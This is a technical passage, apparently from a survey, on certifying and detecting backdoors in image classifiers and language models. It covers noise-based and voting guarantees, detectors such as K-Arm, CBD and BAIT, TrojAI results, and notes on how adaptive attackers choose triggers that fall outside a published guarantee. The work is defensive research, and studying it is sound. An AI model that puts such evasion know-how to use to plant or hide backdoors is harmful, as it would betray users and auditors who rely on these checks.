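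Any method of proving robustness to changes in the input can supply these proofs, including masking for patches. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use Gaussian noise instead. Each model classifies noisy copies of the test image, and p is the share of all these answers that go to the leading class. If the attacker can corrupt R of N parts and the trigger has magnitude Δ, their result implies that the answer is safe when

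(1 − R/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − R/N)) − Δ/σ) > 1/2

The first factor removes the corrupted models. The rest is the bound from CBD's proof, applied to the remaining models. With 100 parts, five of them corrupted, and a trigger whose magnitude equals the noise level σ, the leading class needs more than 86% of the answers. With 20 corrupted parts it needs 93%, or 99% if the trigger is also twice as large.

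### Voting on random samples

Bagging trains each model on a small random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong proved a guarantee for it that, like the simple vote, limits only the number of poisoned images. The attacker may change their pixels and labels in any way. With m poisoned images among n, and samples of k images, a sample contains at least one poisoned image with probability

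q = 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

In the worst case, the attacker controls every model whose sample contains a poisoned image. The leading class then loses at most a share q of the votes and its rival gains at most q, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than 2q.

With MNIST's 60,000 training images and samples of 100, sixty poisoned images give a 9.5% chance (q) that a sample contains at least one of them, so the winning class must lead by more than 2q, or 19 percentage points. At 415 poisoned images, 0.7% of the data, 2q exceeds 100% and even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction. Samples of 30 images raise this limit to about 2.3% of the data, but each model then has only about three examples of each digit to learn from.

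### Drowning the trigger in noise

Adding noise gives a guarantee that takes the trigger's size into account. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treated training a model and classifying a test image as one function of the training set and the test image. They added noise to both inputs to overwhelm whatever the attacker had added. On a subset of MNIST, they showed that such a guarantee was possible in principle, but concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

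*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) developed the approach for different kinds of noise and models. With Gaussian noise, the defender takes these steps:

1. Add fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every training image and train a model.
2. Add noise to the test image and have the model classify it.
3. Repeat both steps many times and take the most common answer.

The prediction is certified if the attacker's total change is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence bound on the leading class's share of the votes. The total change is the magnitude of the perturbation to the whole training set, treated as one large image. Saxena and colleagues point out that RAB's own guarantee does not cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the test image. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends the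 calculation to include the trigger in the test image. If m training images and the test image each change by Δ, the total is Δ√(m + 1).

This total grows quickly. MNIST-17 is a simplified task with 13,007 training images of ones and sevens. Suppose the defender trains 10,000 models with σ = 1 and they all agree. After a correction for checking all 2,163 test images, the confidence bound on p is about 99.8%, which allows a total change of just under 3. For a trigger of magnitude 1, such as one pixel changed from black to white, this covers seven poisoned images. Poisoning 0.5% of the data means 65 images and a total change of 8.1, which would require a σ of at least 2.7. That is nearly three times the difference between black and white, and no model could learn much from images with so much noise.

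BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines bagging with noise that has some probability of replacing each pixel value with one drawn at random from a fixed list. It can do the same to the labels. Its guarantee holds up to a certain number of changed pixels, however large or small each change is, so it suits small, bold patches but is useless against a faint pattern over the whole image.

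BagFlip also treats the label as one more pixel. According to Rose and Oprea, this means that pixels and labels must have the same number of possible values for BagFlip to certify against attacks that change labels. If the pixels are black and white, it can't certify against these attacks on tasks with more than two classes.

### Combining samples with noise

Rose and Oprea combine bagging with Gaussian noise and let the defender set four limits separately: the number of poisoned images, the magnitude of the change to each, whether their labels may change, and the magnitude of the trigger in the test image. They calculate f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are, for samples with no poisoned images, one, two and so on, then average them, weighted by how often each kind of sample occurs. The same method exactly reproduces the guarantees for bagging and BagFlip.

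Sampling helps because each model is trained on only a few of the poisoned images. If 2% of MNIST-17 is poisoned, RAB has to mask the changes to all 260 poisoned images, which have a combined L2 norm of about 16 if each change has norm 1. A sample of 100 images contains about two poisoned ones on average. With those two and the trigger in the test image, the combined norm is only √3, about 1.7.

The table shows the share of votes that the leading class needs under this scheme, for samples of 100 images and σ = 1. The calculation assumes that the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and alters each poisoned image by the same magnitude as the test image.

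| Share of training data poisoned | Magnitude 1 | Magnitude 2 | Magnitude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97.7% | 99.87% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 2% | 95% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

With 10,000 models, the defender can establish a share of at most about 99.8%, which is too low for every entry in the magnitude 3 column. A 3×3 white square in a black corner has this magnitude. More noise would lower the required shares, but it would also make the images harder to classify, so the models would agree less often.

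Rose and Oprea tested backdoors of magnitude 1 on MNIST and MNIST-17, and of magnitude 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of it. A magnitude of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by just over two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST-17, they report a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the data poisoned, whereas RAB certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% was poisoned.

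The certified accuracy at 2% shows that the method tolerates far more poisoning than RAB, but the guarantee is still too weak to establish that the resulting classifier is useful at that level. A program that gave every image the same label would be right on about half of a two-class test set, and no attacker could change its answers.

Knowing that the attacker's changes are small also helps little unless they are very small. In a test on MNIST without triggers in the test images, the defender could certify against many more poisoned images than with plain bagging when each image was changed by a magnitude of at most 1. At magnitude 2, the advantage had almost disappeared. For larger changes, Rose and Oprea recommend plain bagging without noise.

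Noise on the labels hurts the model even more, because the label is its only information about what a training image shows. Label noise beat plain bagging only on the two-class tasks. On MNIST-17, heavy noise on both pixels and labels produced certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set, in a test where the attacker could change labels but not the test image.

### Limiting what one image can teach

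Saxena and colleagues also train with differential privacy, a technique from privacy research. It limits how much the result of a calculation can reveal about any one record in the data. The same limit restricts how much one poisoned record can change the result.

The training method, DP-SGD, works on a small random batch of images at a time. For each image, it calculates the adjustment to the weights that would improve the model's answer and scales it down if it exceeds a maximum length. It then sums the adjustments in the batch and adds Gaussian noise. A poisoned image can therefore change the weights only by a limited amount in each step, and the noise partly hides that change. At test time, the defender also adds noise to the input.

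The two kinds of noise were hard to combine in one proof. Earlier methods could do it exactly only in simple cases, such as Gaussian noise followed by more Gaussian noise. Saxena and colleagues describe each random step by its privacy profile, a curve that measures how well an observer who sees the output could tell two neighbouring inputs apart. Existing software can combine these curves numerically for any kind of random step.

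The larger the trigger, the fewer poisoned training images the guarantee can cover. Saxena and colleagues found that, at their settings, the noisy batches behave much like ordinary Gaussian noise, which allows a rough calculation of this tradeoff. For eight passes through CIFAR-10, with batches of about 128 images and a noise level of three times the maximum length, an answer with 99% of the votes tolerates about 49 added or removed training images if the test image has no trigger. It tolerates about 44 if the trigger is as large as the input noise σ, about 25 if the trigger is twice as large, and none if the trigger reaches 2.33σ.

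The triggers they tested were small. In one MNIST experiment, the trigger's magnitude was at most 0.2, enough to brighten one pixel by a fifth of the range from black to white. For poisoning without a trigger, they report higher certified accuracy than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023). They also found that this analysis wrongly assumed that changing several training images could shift the weights no further than changing one. Its guarantees for more than one poisoned image were therefore too strong and need to be recalculated.

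The methods limit different things, so one cannot rank their trigger sizes on a single scale:

| Method | Limit on the training data | Limit on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Partition vote or plain bagging | Number of images | None, but the guarantee compares answers to the same triggered image |
| PECAN | Number of images | Whatever the robustness proof for each model allows |
| RAB | Total magnitude over all images | Magnitude, in the extended calculation |
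| BagFlip | Number of images, and of pixels changed in each | Number of pixels |
| Saxena and colleagues | Number of images, optionally with a magnitude for each | Magnitude |
| Rose and Oprea | Number of images, and a magnitude for each | Magnitude |

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something already in the scene, such as an ordinary object, and the attacker only changes labels. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* argues that certified robustness to small input changes does not cover semantic or physical backdoors. This is correct for guarantees about the input alone, but a vote that tolerates 50 poisoned images also tolerates 50 relabelled photographs of people in sunglasses, because its guarantee does not depend on what the images show.

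### The cost in training and accuracy

All these guarantees except RAB's and those for DP-SGD rely on models trained on only a fraction of the data. For MNIST, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models, each on a sample of 300 images in the backdoor tests. For CIFAR-10, they trained 1,000 models, each on 1,000 of the 50,000 images. Each model made 200 passes over its sample. For MNIST this adds up to 600 million image presentations, about 500 times as many as training a single model on all the data for 20 passes. RAB needs 12 billion presentations for the same number of models because each one trains on the full dataset.

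The defender trains the models once and can reuse them for every test image, but certifying an image takes one prediction from each model. For BagFlip, working out the limits also takes a lot of computation. For samples of 100 MNIST images with five changed pixels each, Rose and Oprea's scaling estimates give on the order of 250,000 steps with their formula and several billion with the original one.

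A partition vote takes much less computation, since each training image goes to only one model. Training 100 models on 100 parts takes about as many image presentations as training one model on everything with the same number of passes. But the models are weaker because each one has only 500 CIFAR-10 images. DP-SGD uses all the images but has to be repeated many times to estimate the votes, which Saxena and colleagues list as a limitation. The defender must also check R + 1 combinations of added and removed images for a limit of R, which is manageable for moderate R.

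Saxena and colleagues offset the loss of accuracy by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. This adds an assumption to the guarantee, because the proof covers changes to the new training data but treats the starting weights as fixed. A backdoor already in the downloaded network could therefore be in every model that votes. Rose and Oprea trained all their models from random starting weights, which avoids the problem.

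### Text models

A defender cannot add Gaussian noise to a word, so smoothing has to randomly delete or replace whole words, or randomly change the model's weights. CROWD, a 2024 method by Sun, Sen and Ruan, is a smoothing certificate designed for language tasks. Partition votes work on text without modification, because their guarantee depends only on how many models a poisoned example can reach. Training hundreds of models on separate parts of the data is realistic for a small text classifier but hardly for a large language model. The vote needs a fixed list of answers, as does the outlier test on mask sizes.

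### Why a finished model cannot inherit the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure of sampling, adding noise, training and voting. Someone who receives one finished model cannot calculate it, because the model's weights do not show how other models trained on slightly different data would have voted. Receiving all 10,000 models would not help either, because a supplier who controls training could put the same backdoor into every one, and they would all vote for the attacker's answer. To calculate the guarantee, the user would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

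A user can still have the model classify noisy copies of each image and take the most common answer, as in the defence against warped triggers. Cohen and colleagues' bound holds for any model, backdoored or not, so a trigger of magnitude below σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the winning answer. At σ = 0.25 and a winning share p of 99%, the limit is 0.58, which covers a faint pattern but not a bold 2×2 patch. A model that has never trained on noisy images may also reach a 99% share on only a few images.

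## Choosing tests by trigger size, access and cost

A user who receives a finished model cannot repeat its training, but can test the model and check its input images. Which tests to run depends on the triggers an attacker could use and on what the defender has access to. A certified test is worth running only if its guarantee covers a trigger that less demanding tests would miss.

### A decision procedure

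1. List the triggers that an attacker could realistically use, with the area and perturbation magnitude of each.
2. List what the defender has: the model's weights or only its answers, clean images, the training data, the incoming images, control over training, and computing time.
3. Decide what will happen after an alarm, then run the cheap tests that suit both lists.
4. For each trigger that these tests might miss, look for a guarantee that covers it at its actual size, and pay for that guarantee if there is one.
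5. If some triggers remain uncovered, check incoming images for as long as the model is in use, or choose another model.

How images reach the model narrows the first list. If they come from a camera the attacker doesn't control, the attacker has to put something in front of it, and a sticker or a pair of sunglasses is more likely than a pattern that shifts each pixel value by three brightness steps. If users upload image files, an attacker can change every pixel slightly, so faint patterns, blends and warps also belong on the list.

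A short list of possible triggers can also make a test more accurate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, describes two input checks that work better if the defender assumes a particular kind of trigger, such as a colour filter instead of a patch. The defender risks assuming the wrong kind.

The defender's access rules out some tests. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and CatchBackdoor need the model's weights. CBD needs only the labels the model returns, but the defender must know the architecture to train shadow models. A defender without clean images can use MM-BD, or start CatchBackdoor from random noise. Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor on digit networks with five kinds of backdoor, comparing the chain of neurons its search found with the one responsible for the backdoor. The overlap levelled off at about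 60% after 35 rounds, whether the search started from a clean digit, noise or an image from another dataset.

The defender should also record where the clean images came from, because an attacker may have tampered with them. One TrojAI team built a network that corrects the internal activations of suspect traffic-sign models by comparing them with activations on 300 reference images. The attack success rate after correction was 17.8% with clean images from the right domain, 25.7% when five of the 300 were poisoned, and 29.0% when the images came from a different domain.

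### Tests for each kind of trigger

The table assumes 32×32 colour images.

| Trigger | Tests with only the model | Tests with training data or inputs | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint additive pattern, magnitude up to 0.75 | CBD, K-Arm | RPP, if the classes are balanced | CBD, if the trigger survives heavy noise | CBD: 100 shadow models (about an hour), then 7 seconds per model |
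| Patch up to 3×3 | K-Arm, Neural Cleanse, MM-BD | STRIP, activation clustering | Masking, for each image; Pham and Sun's proof, for very small networks | K-Arm: about 5 minutes per model. Masking: 65 predictions per image. Proof: from half an hour to over 10 hours per target class |
| Medium patch, 4×4 to 10×10 | K-Arm, MM-BD, CatchBackdoor | STRIP, label checks | Masking, for each image | Masking: 50 predictions per image for patches up to 8×8 |
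| Large visible patch, over 10×10 | CatchBackdoor, MM-BD | Looking at the images, label checks, STRIP | Masking, but few images may qualify | Looking: 10 minutes for 300 images. Masking: 26 predictions per image for patches up to 16×16 |
| Whole-image blend or warp | MM-BD; K-Arm for some blends | Xian and colleagues' feature check; activation clustering for blends | CBD for some blends, none for warps | Feature check: 1,000 clean images for a 5% limit on false alarms |

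The times come from different machines and networks, so they are only a rough guide. The table leaves out certified training, which is available for every kind of trigger but only to a defender who controls training. A vote among 100 models takes little compute, but even a unanimous vote tolerates only about 50 added images.

A defender who has other models of the same architecture, some known to be clean and some known to have backdoors, can also use weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't run the model on any images. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models and much less well on large ones, where the backdoor's trace becomes statistically insignificant. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computation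 than weight analysis.

In the TrojAI results, larger triggers weren't consistently harder to find. In the image round of September 2022, some triggers were coloured polygons and others were colour filters, many of which covered the whole picture. Detection accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when no filter was present. The teams had 288 models to develop their detectors on, which may have helped them recognise the filters. The analysis also included only detectors that had performed well overall.

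Results for patch size are inconsistent. In an object-detection round in August 2022, detectors were 89% accurate when the trigger covered less than 6% of the object and 78% accurate when it covered more. The TrojAI report states the opposite in its text, that larger triggers were easier to find. The 89% figure comes from 770 judgements by 70 detectors, which implies only 11 models. In the next object-detection round, trigger size hardly affected the best team's detectors, while two weaker teams did worse on small triggers.

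For language models, the defender can avoid searching for a long trigger by searching for the attacker's chosen output. BAIT, a method from a TrojAI team, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and appends it to many harmless prompts. In a backdoored model, the rest of the attacker's text tends to remain likely whatever the prompt, while a clean model's continuation usually depends on the prompt. On a set of mostly open models, about half with backdoors, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the output together. BAIT works only if the attacker chose a fixed output text.

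### Screening 1,000 models

Suppose a company wants to screen 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, 20 of which have a backdoor with a 2×2 patch trigger. The table is based on the detection rates that Xiang and colleagues measured for this trigger.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 49 | 71% |
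| CBD, 20 reference values discarded | 15 | 5 | 245 | 94% |
| CBD, none discarded | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

K-Arm looks like the best choice here unless false alarms are very expensive. It finds ten more backdoors than the strictest setting of CBD but raises 59 more alarms, so the company investigates about six extra models for each extra backdoor found. The most aggressive setting of CBD finds fewer backdoors than K-Arm and raises more alarms.

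But Xiang and colleagues tuned K-Arm's threshold on labelled models. The company has no labelled models, so it could get more false alarms or more misses. With a threshold tuned the same way, CBD's statistic would catch 13 of the 20 backdoored models, so K-Arm still does better on this trigger.

CBD's strictest setting may also produce false alarms, although the test found none. The paper doesn't state how many clean models were in this test. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which fits 20 models and rules out 50, because 25% of 50 is not a whole number. With zero alarms in 20 models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, or 136 of the company's 980 clean models. CBD's theorem gives a tighter limit if its assumption about the shadow models holds. With 100 shadow models, the average false positive rate is at most 5.9%, or 58 models, and there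 is a 95% chance that the rate is below about 10%, or 98 models.

The detection rates are just as uncertain, since each comes from 20 attacks. K-Arm detected all 20, but its true rate could still be 86%, in which case it would miss about three of the company's backdoored models. CBD detected 10 of 20, so its true rate could be from 27% to 73%.

CBD takes less computing time than K-Arm. At the published speeds, training and measuring 100 shadow models takes about 63 minutes, and then testing 1,000 models takes just under two hours. K-Arm would take 77 hours to test the same 1,000 models at its average speed in TrojAI, though it would probably be faster on images as small as these. If the 1,000 models had ten different architectures, CBD would need ten sets of shadow models and take about 12.5 hours in total.

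Investigating the alarms may cost more than running the tests. If an expert spends two hours on each flagged model, K-Arm's alarms take 138 hours, while CBD's take 520 at the aggressive setting and 20 at the strictest.

### When to pay for a guarantee

The best argument for a guarantee is that nobody knows what triggers future attackers will use. Detectors that learn from examples can fail on unfamiliar cases: the meta-classifier MNTD did well on CIFAR-10 but missed most attacks on traffic signs and house numbers. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI detectors easily overfitted to the models they were developed on, and that moving a technique from images to language took a lot of work. CBD's theorem uses no examples of attacks, so it covers new triggers as well as known ones, provided they meet its condition.

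CBD's theorem rarely covers large triggers. Even for the 2×2 patches in the screening example, it covers only one of the 20 backdoored models at the strictest setting and five at the most aggressive one. A clean result from CBD is therefore weak evidence that a model has no patch trigger. Before testing, each of the 1,000 models has a 2% chance of being backdoored. That chance falls to 1% if the model passes the strictest CBD test, and to about 0.3% if it passes K-Arm, even if K-Arm's true detection rate is only 86%.

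A company that runs a power grid has more to lose from a backdoor than one that sorts holiday photographs, so it can justify running more tests and accepting more false alarms. It should add a certified test if the guarantee covers a trigger on its list, but higher stakes don't change which triggers the guarantee covers.

A defender can estimate the range of CBD's guarantee before running the full test. Ten shadow models take less than seven minutes on CIFAR-10 and give a rough value for the alarm threshold. The defender then puts this threshold and an assumed robustness, such as 99%, into the theorem's condition and compares the resulting limit with the magnitudes on the list.

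Suppose a company has downloaded a traffic-sign classifier for a roadside camera. It has 1,000 clean photographs but no training data, and is worried about stickers of up to 8×8 pixels in a 32×32 image. CBD's guarantee would not help, because a bold sticker of that size far exceeds its limit. The company can run K-Arm and MM-BD on the model, then use masking on incoming images. At 4.6 milliseconds per prediction, the speed measured for the traffic-sign network in the STRIP study, 50 predictions run one after another take about a quarter of a second. Before deciding whether masking is worth the delay, the company can measure how many of its clean photographs qualify for the masking guarantee.

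An attacker who uploads files to a website can add a faint pattern that no reviewer would notice, and CBD's guarantee can cover such a pattern. On CIFAR-10, CBD at its strictest setting detected a faint chessboard pattern better than K-Arm did and certified its detection of most of those attacks, so the hour spent on shadow models is worthwhile in this case.

### Attackers who know the test

The detection rates were measured against attackers who made no attempt to evade the test. Reese and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which adaptive attackers easily break heuristic defences. An attack designed to evade STRIP weakened it but gave clean images abnormal entropies, and one designed to evade K-Arm weakened it but made the model much less accurate. Defenders can check for these side effects, though a better attack might avoid them.

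An attacker may also evade a test by using a less reliable trigger, which can be enough if the model receives it many times. The TrojAI evaluators ran existing detectors on language models that were left out of the official tests because their triggers worked too rarely. For models that answer questions about a text, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. For larger, general-purpose models, four detectors had ranked every model correctly in the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that a detector's score may not carry over to weaker backdoors.

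A certified detector is more reliable against an informed attacker, but only for triggers its guarantee covers. Knowing how CBD works does not help an attacker whose trigger meets the theorem's condition. However, an attacker can use the published condition to choose a trigger outside the guarantee, such as a larger one or one that fails under heavy noise. A defender who expects informed attackers should therefore combine CBD with tests that work on those triggers.

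### Combining tests

A defender can reject a model if any one test flags it, or only if several do. Suppose there are 20 CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers and 20 with the faint chessboard trigger. K-Arm detects all 20 patch models and 16 of the chessboard models, while CBD at its strictest setting detects 10 patch models and all 20 chessboard models. Rejecting every model that either test flags catches all 40, with no more false alarms in the published results than K-Arm alone. Rejecting only models that both tests flag would catch 10 patch models and 16 chessboard models.

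The gain from combining two tests is harder to predict when both often miss the same type of trigger. Of 20 models with a blended pattern, K-Arm detected 11 and CBD nine. Together they would detect between 11 and 20, depending on how many models both detected. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from one team, probably because their mistakes overlapped less. Combining detectors improved results on the main test models, but less consistently on a further set held back for later.

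Xiang and colleagues hope that certified detection and certified training will together cover all attacks. Training would then have to deal with the weak ones, such as those with few poisoned images or a trigger that is hard to learn. Certified detection currently suits users who receive a model, while certified training suits those who train one. A company that trains its own models on outside data could use both if it also had clean images for the shadow models.

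Even a defender who runs both certified tests would have no guarantee against some ordinary attacks. For the 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, the attackers poisoned 3% of the training data, or about 1,500 images, which is roughly 30 times as many as a vote among 100 models can tolerate. Adding noise to the training images would not help much either, because the patches change pixels too much and appear in too many images for the published settings. At its strictest setting, CBD certified only one of these 20 attacks, so 19 would have had no guarantee from either method. K-Arm detected all 20, which is a good reason to run a heuristic test as well.

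CBD's guarantee does not cover models with several triggers or triggers that work only on certain classes. TrojAI included both, with up to four triggers in one model. Trigger inversion can also work less well when several triggers share a target class. Masking incoming images still works in these cases if each trigger is a single patch, because its guarantee does not depend on what else the model has learned.

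### Audit practice

TrojAI is a useful example for an audit because its teams could not see the test models and so could not adjust their detectors by hand to fit them. Over the programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, then released some for development and kept the rest. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the evaluators ran on their own machines without an internet connection. A buyer can do something similar on a small scale by planting backdoors in a few models and testing a vendor's detector on them.

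The evaluators also measured whether a detector's stated probabilities were reliable, using cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every model scores 0.69. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it ranked models better than chance while often being confidently wrong. Another team's detector had an AUC of 0.91 and a cross-entropy of 0.34. An auditor who has to accept or reject a single model needs reliable probabilities as well as a good ranking.

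False alarms were a persistent problem. Some came from ordinary errors, and others from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without an attacker, such as linking cows to grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. An investigator should therefore test a reconstructed trigger on new images before dismissing the alarm, even if nobody seems to have planted the trigger.

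Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on incoming data and continuous monitoring, rather than relying on any single safeguard. Developers have to keep checking data after the first download because large image collections are often spread over many websites, and an attacker can buy an expired web address and replace the images that developers later download from it.

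Repairing a model that fails the audit is risky. In TrojAI's image repair round, removing selected weights reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but left accuracy on clean images at 71% for backdoored models and only 51% for clean models. Repairing every model as a precaution would therefore ruin many clean ones. The network that corrects internal activations reduced the attack success rate to 7% and left accuracies of 96% and 98%, but its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues warn that a defender still cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. A company choosing among 1,000 similar models can discard all 69 that K-Arm flags, but a company that has commissioned only one model has to investigate the alarm or pay to train another.
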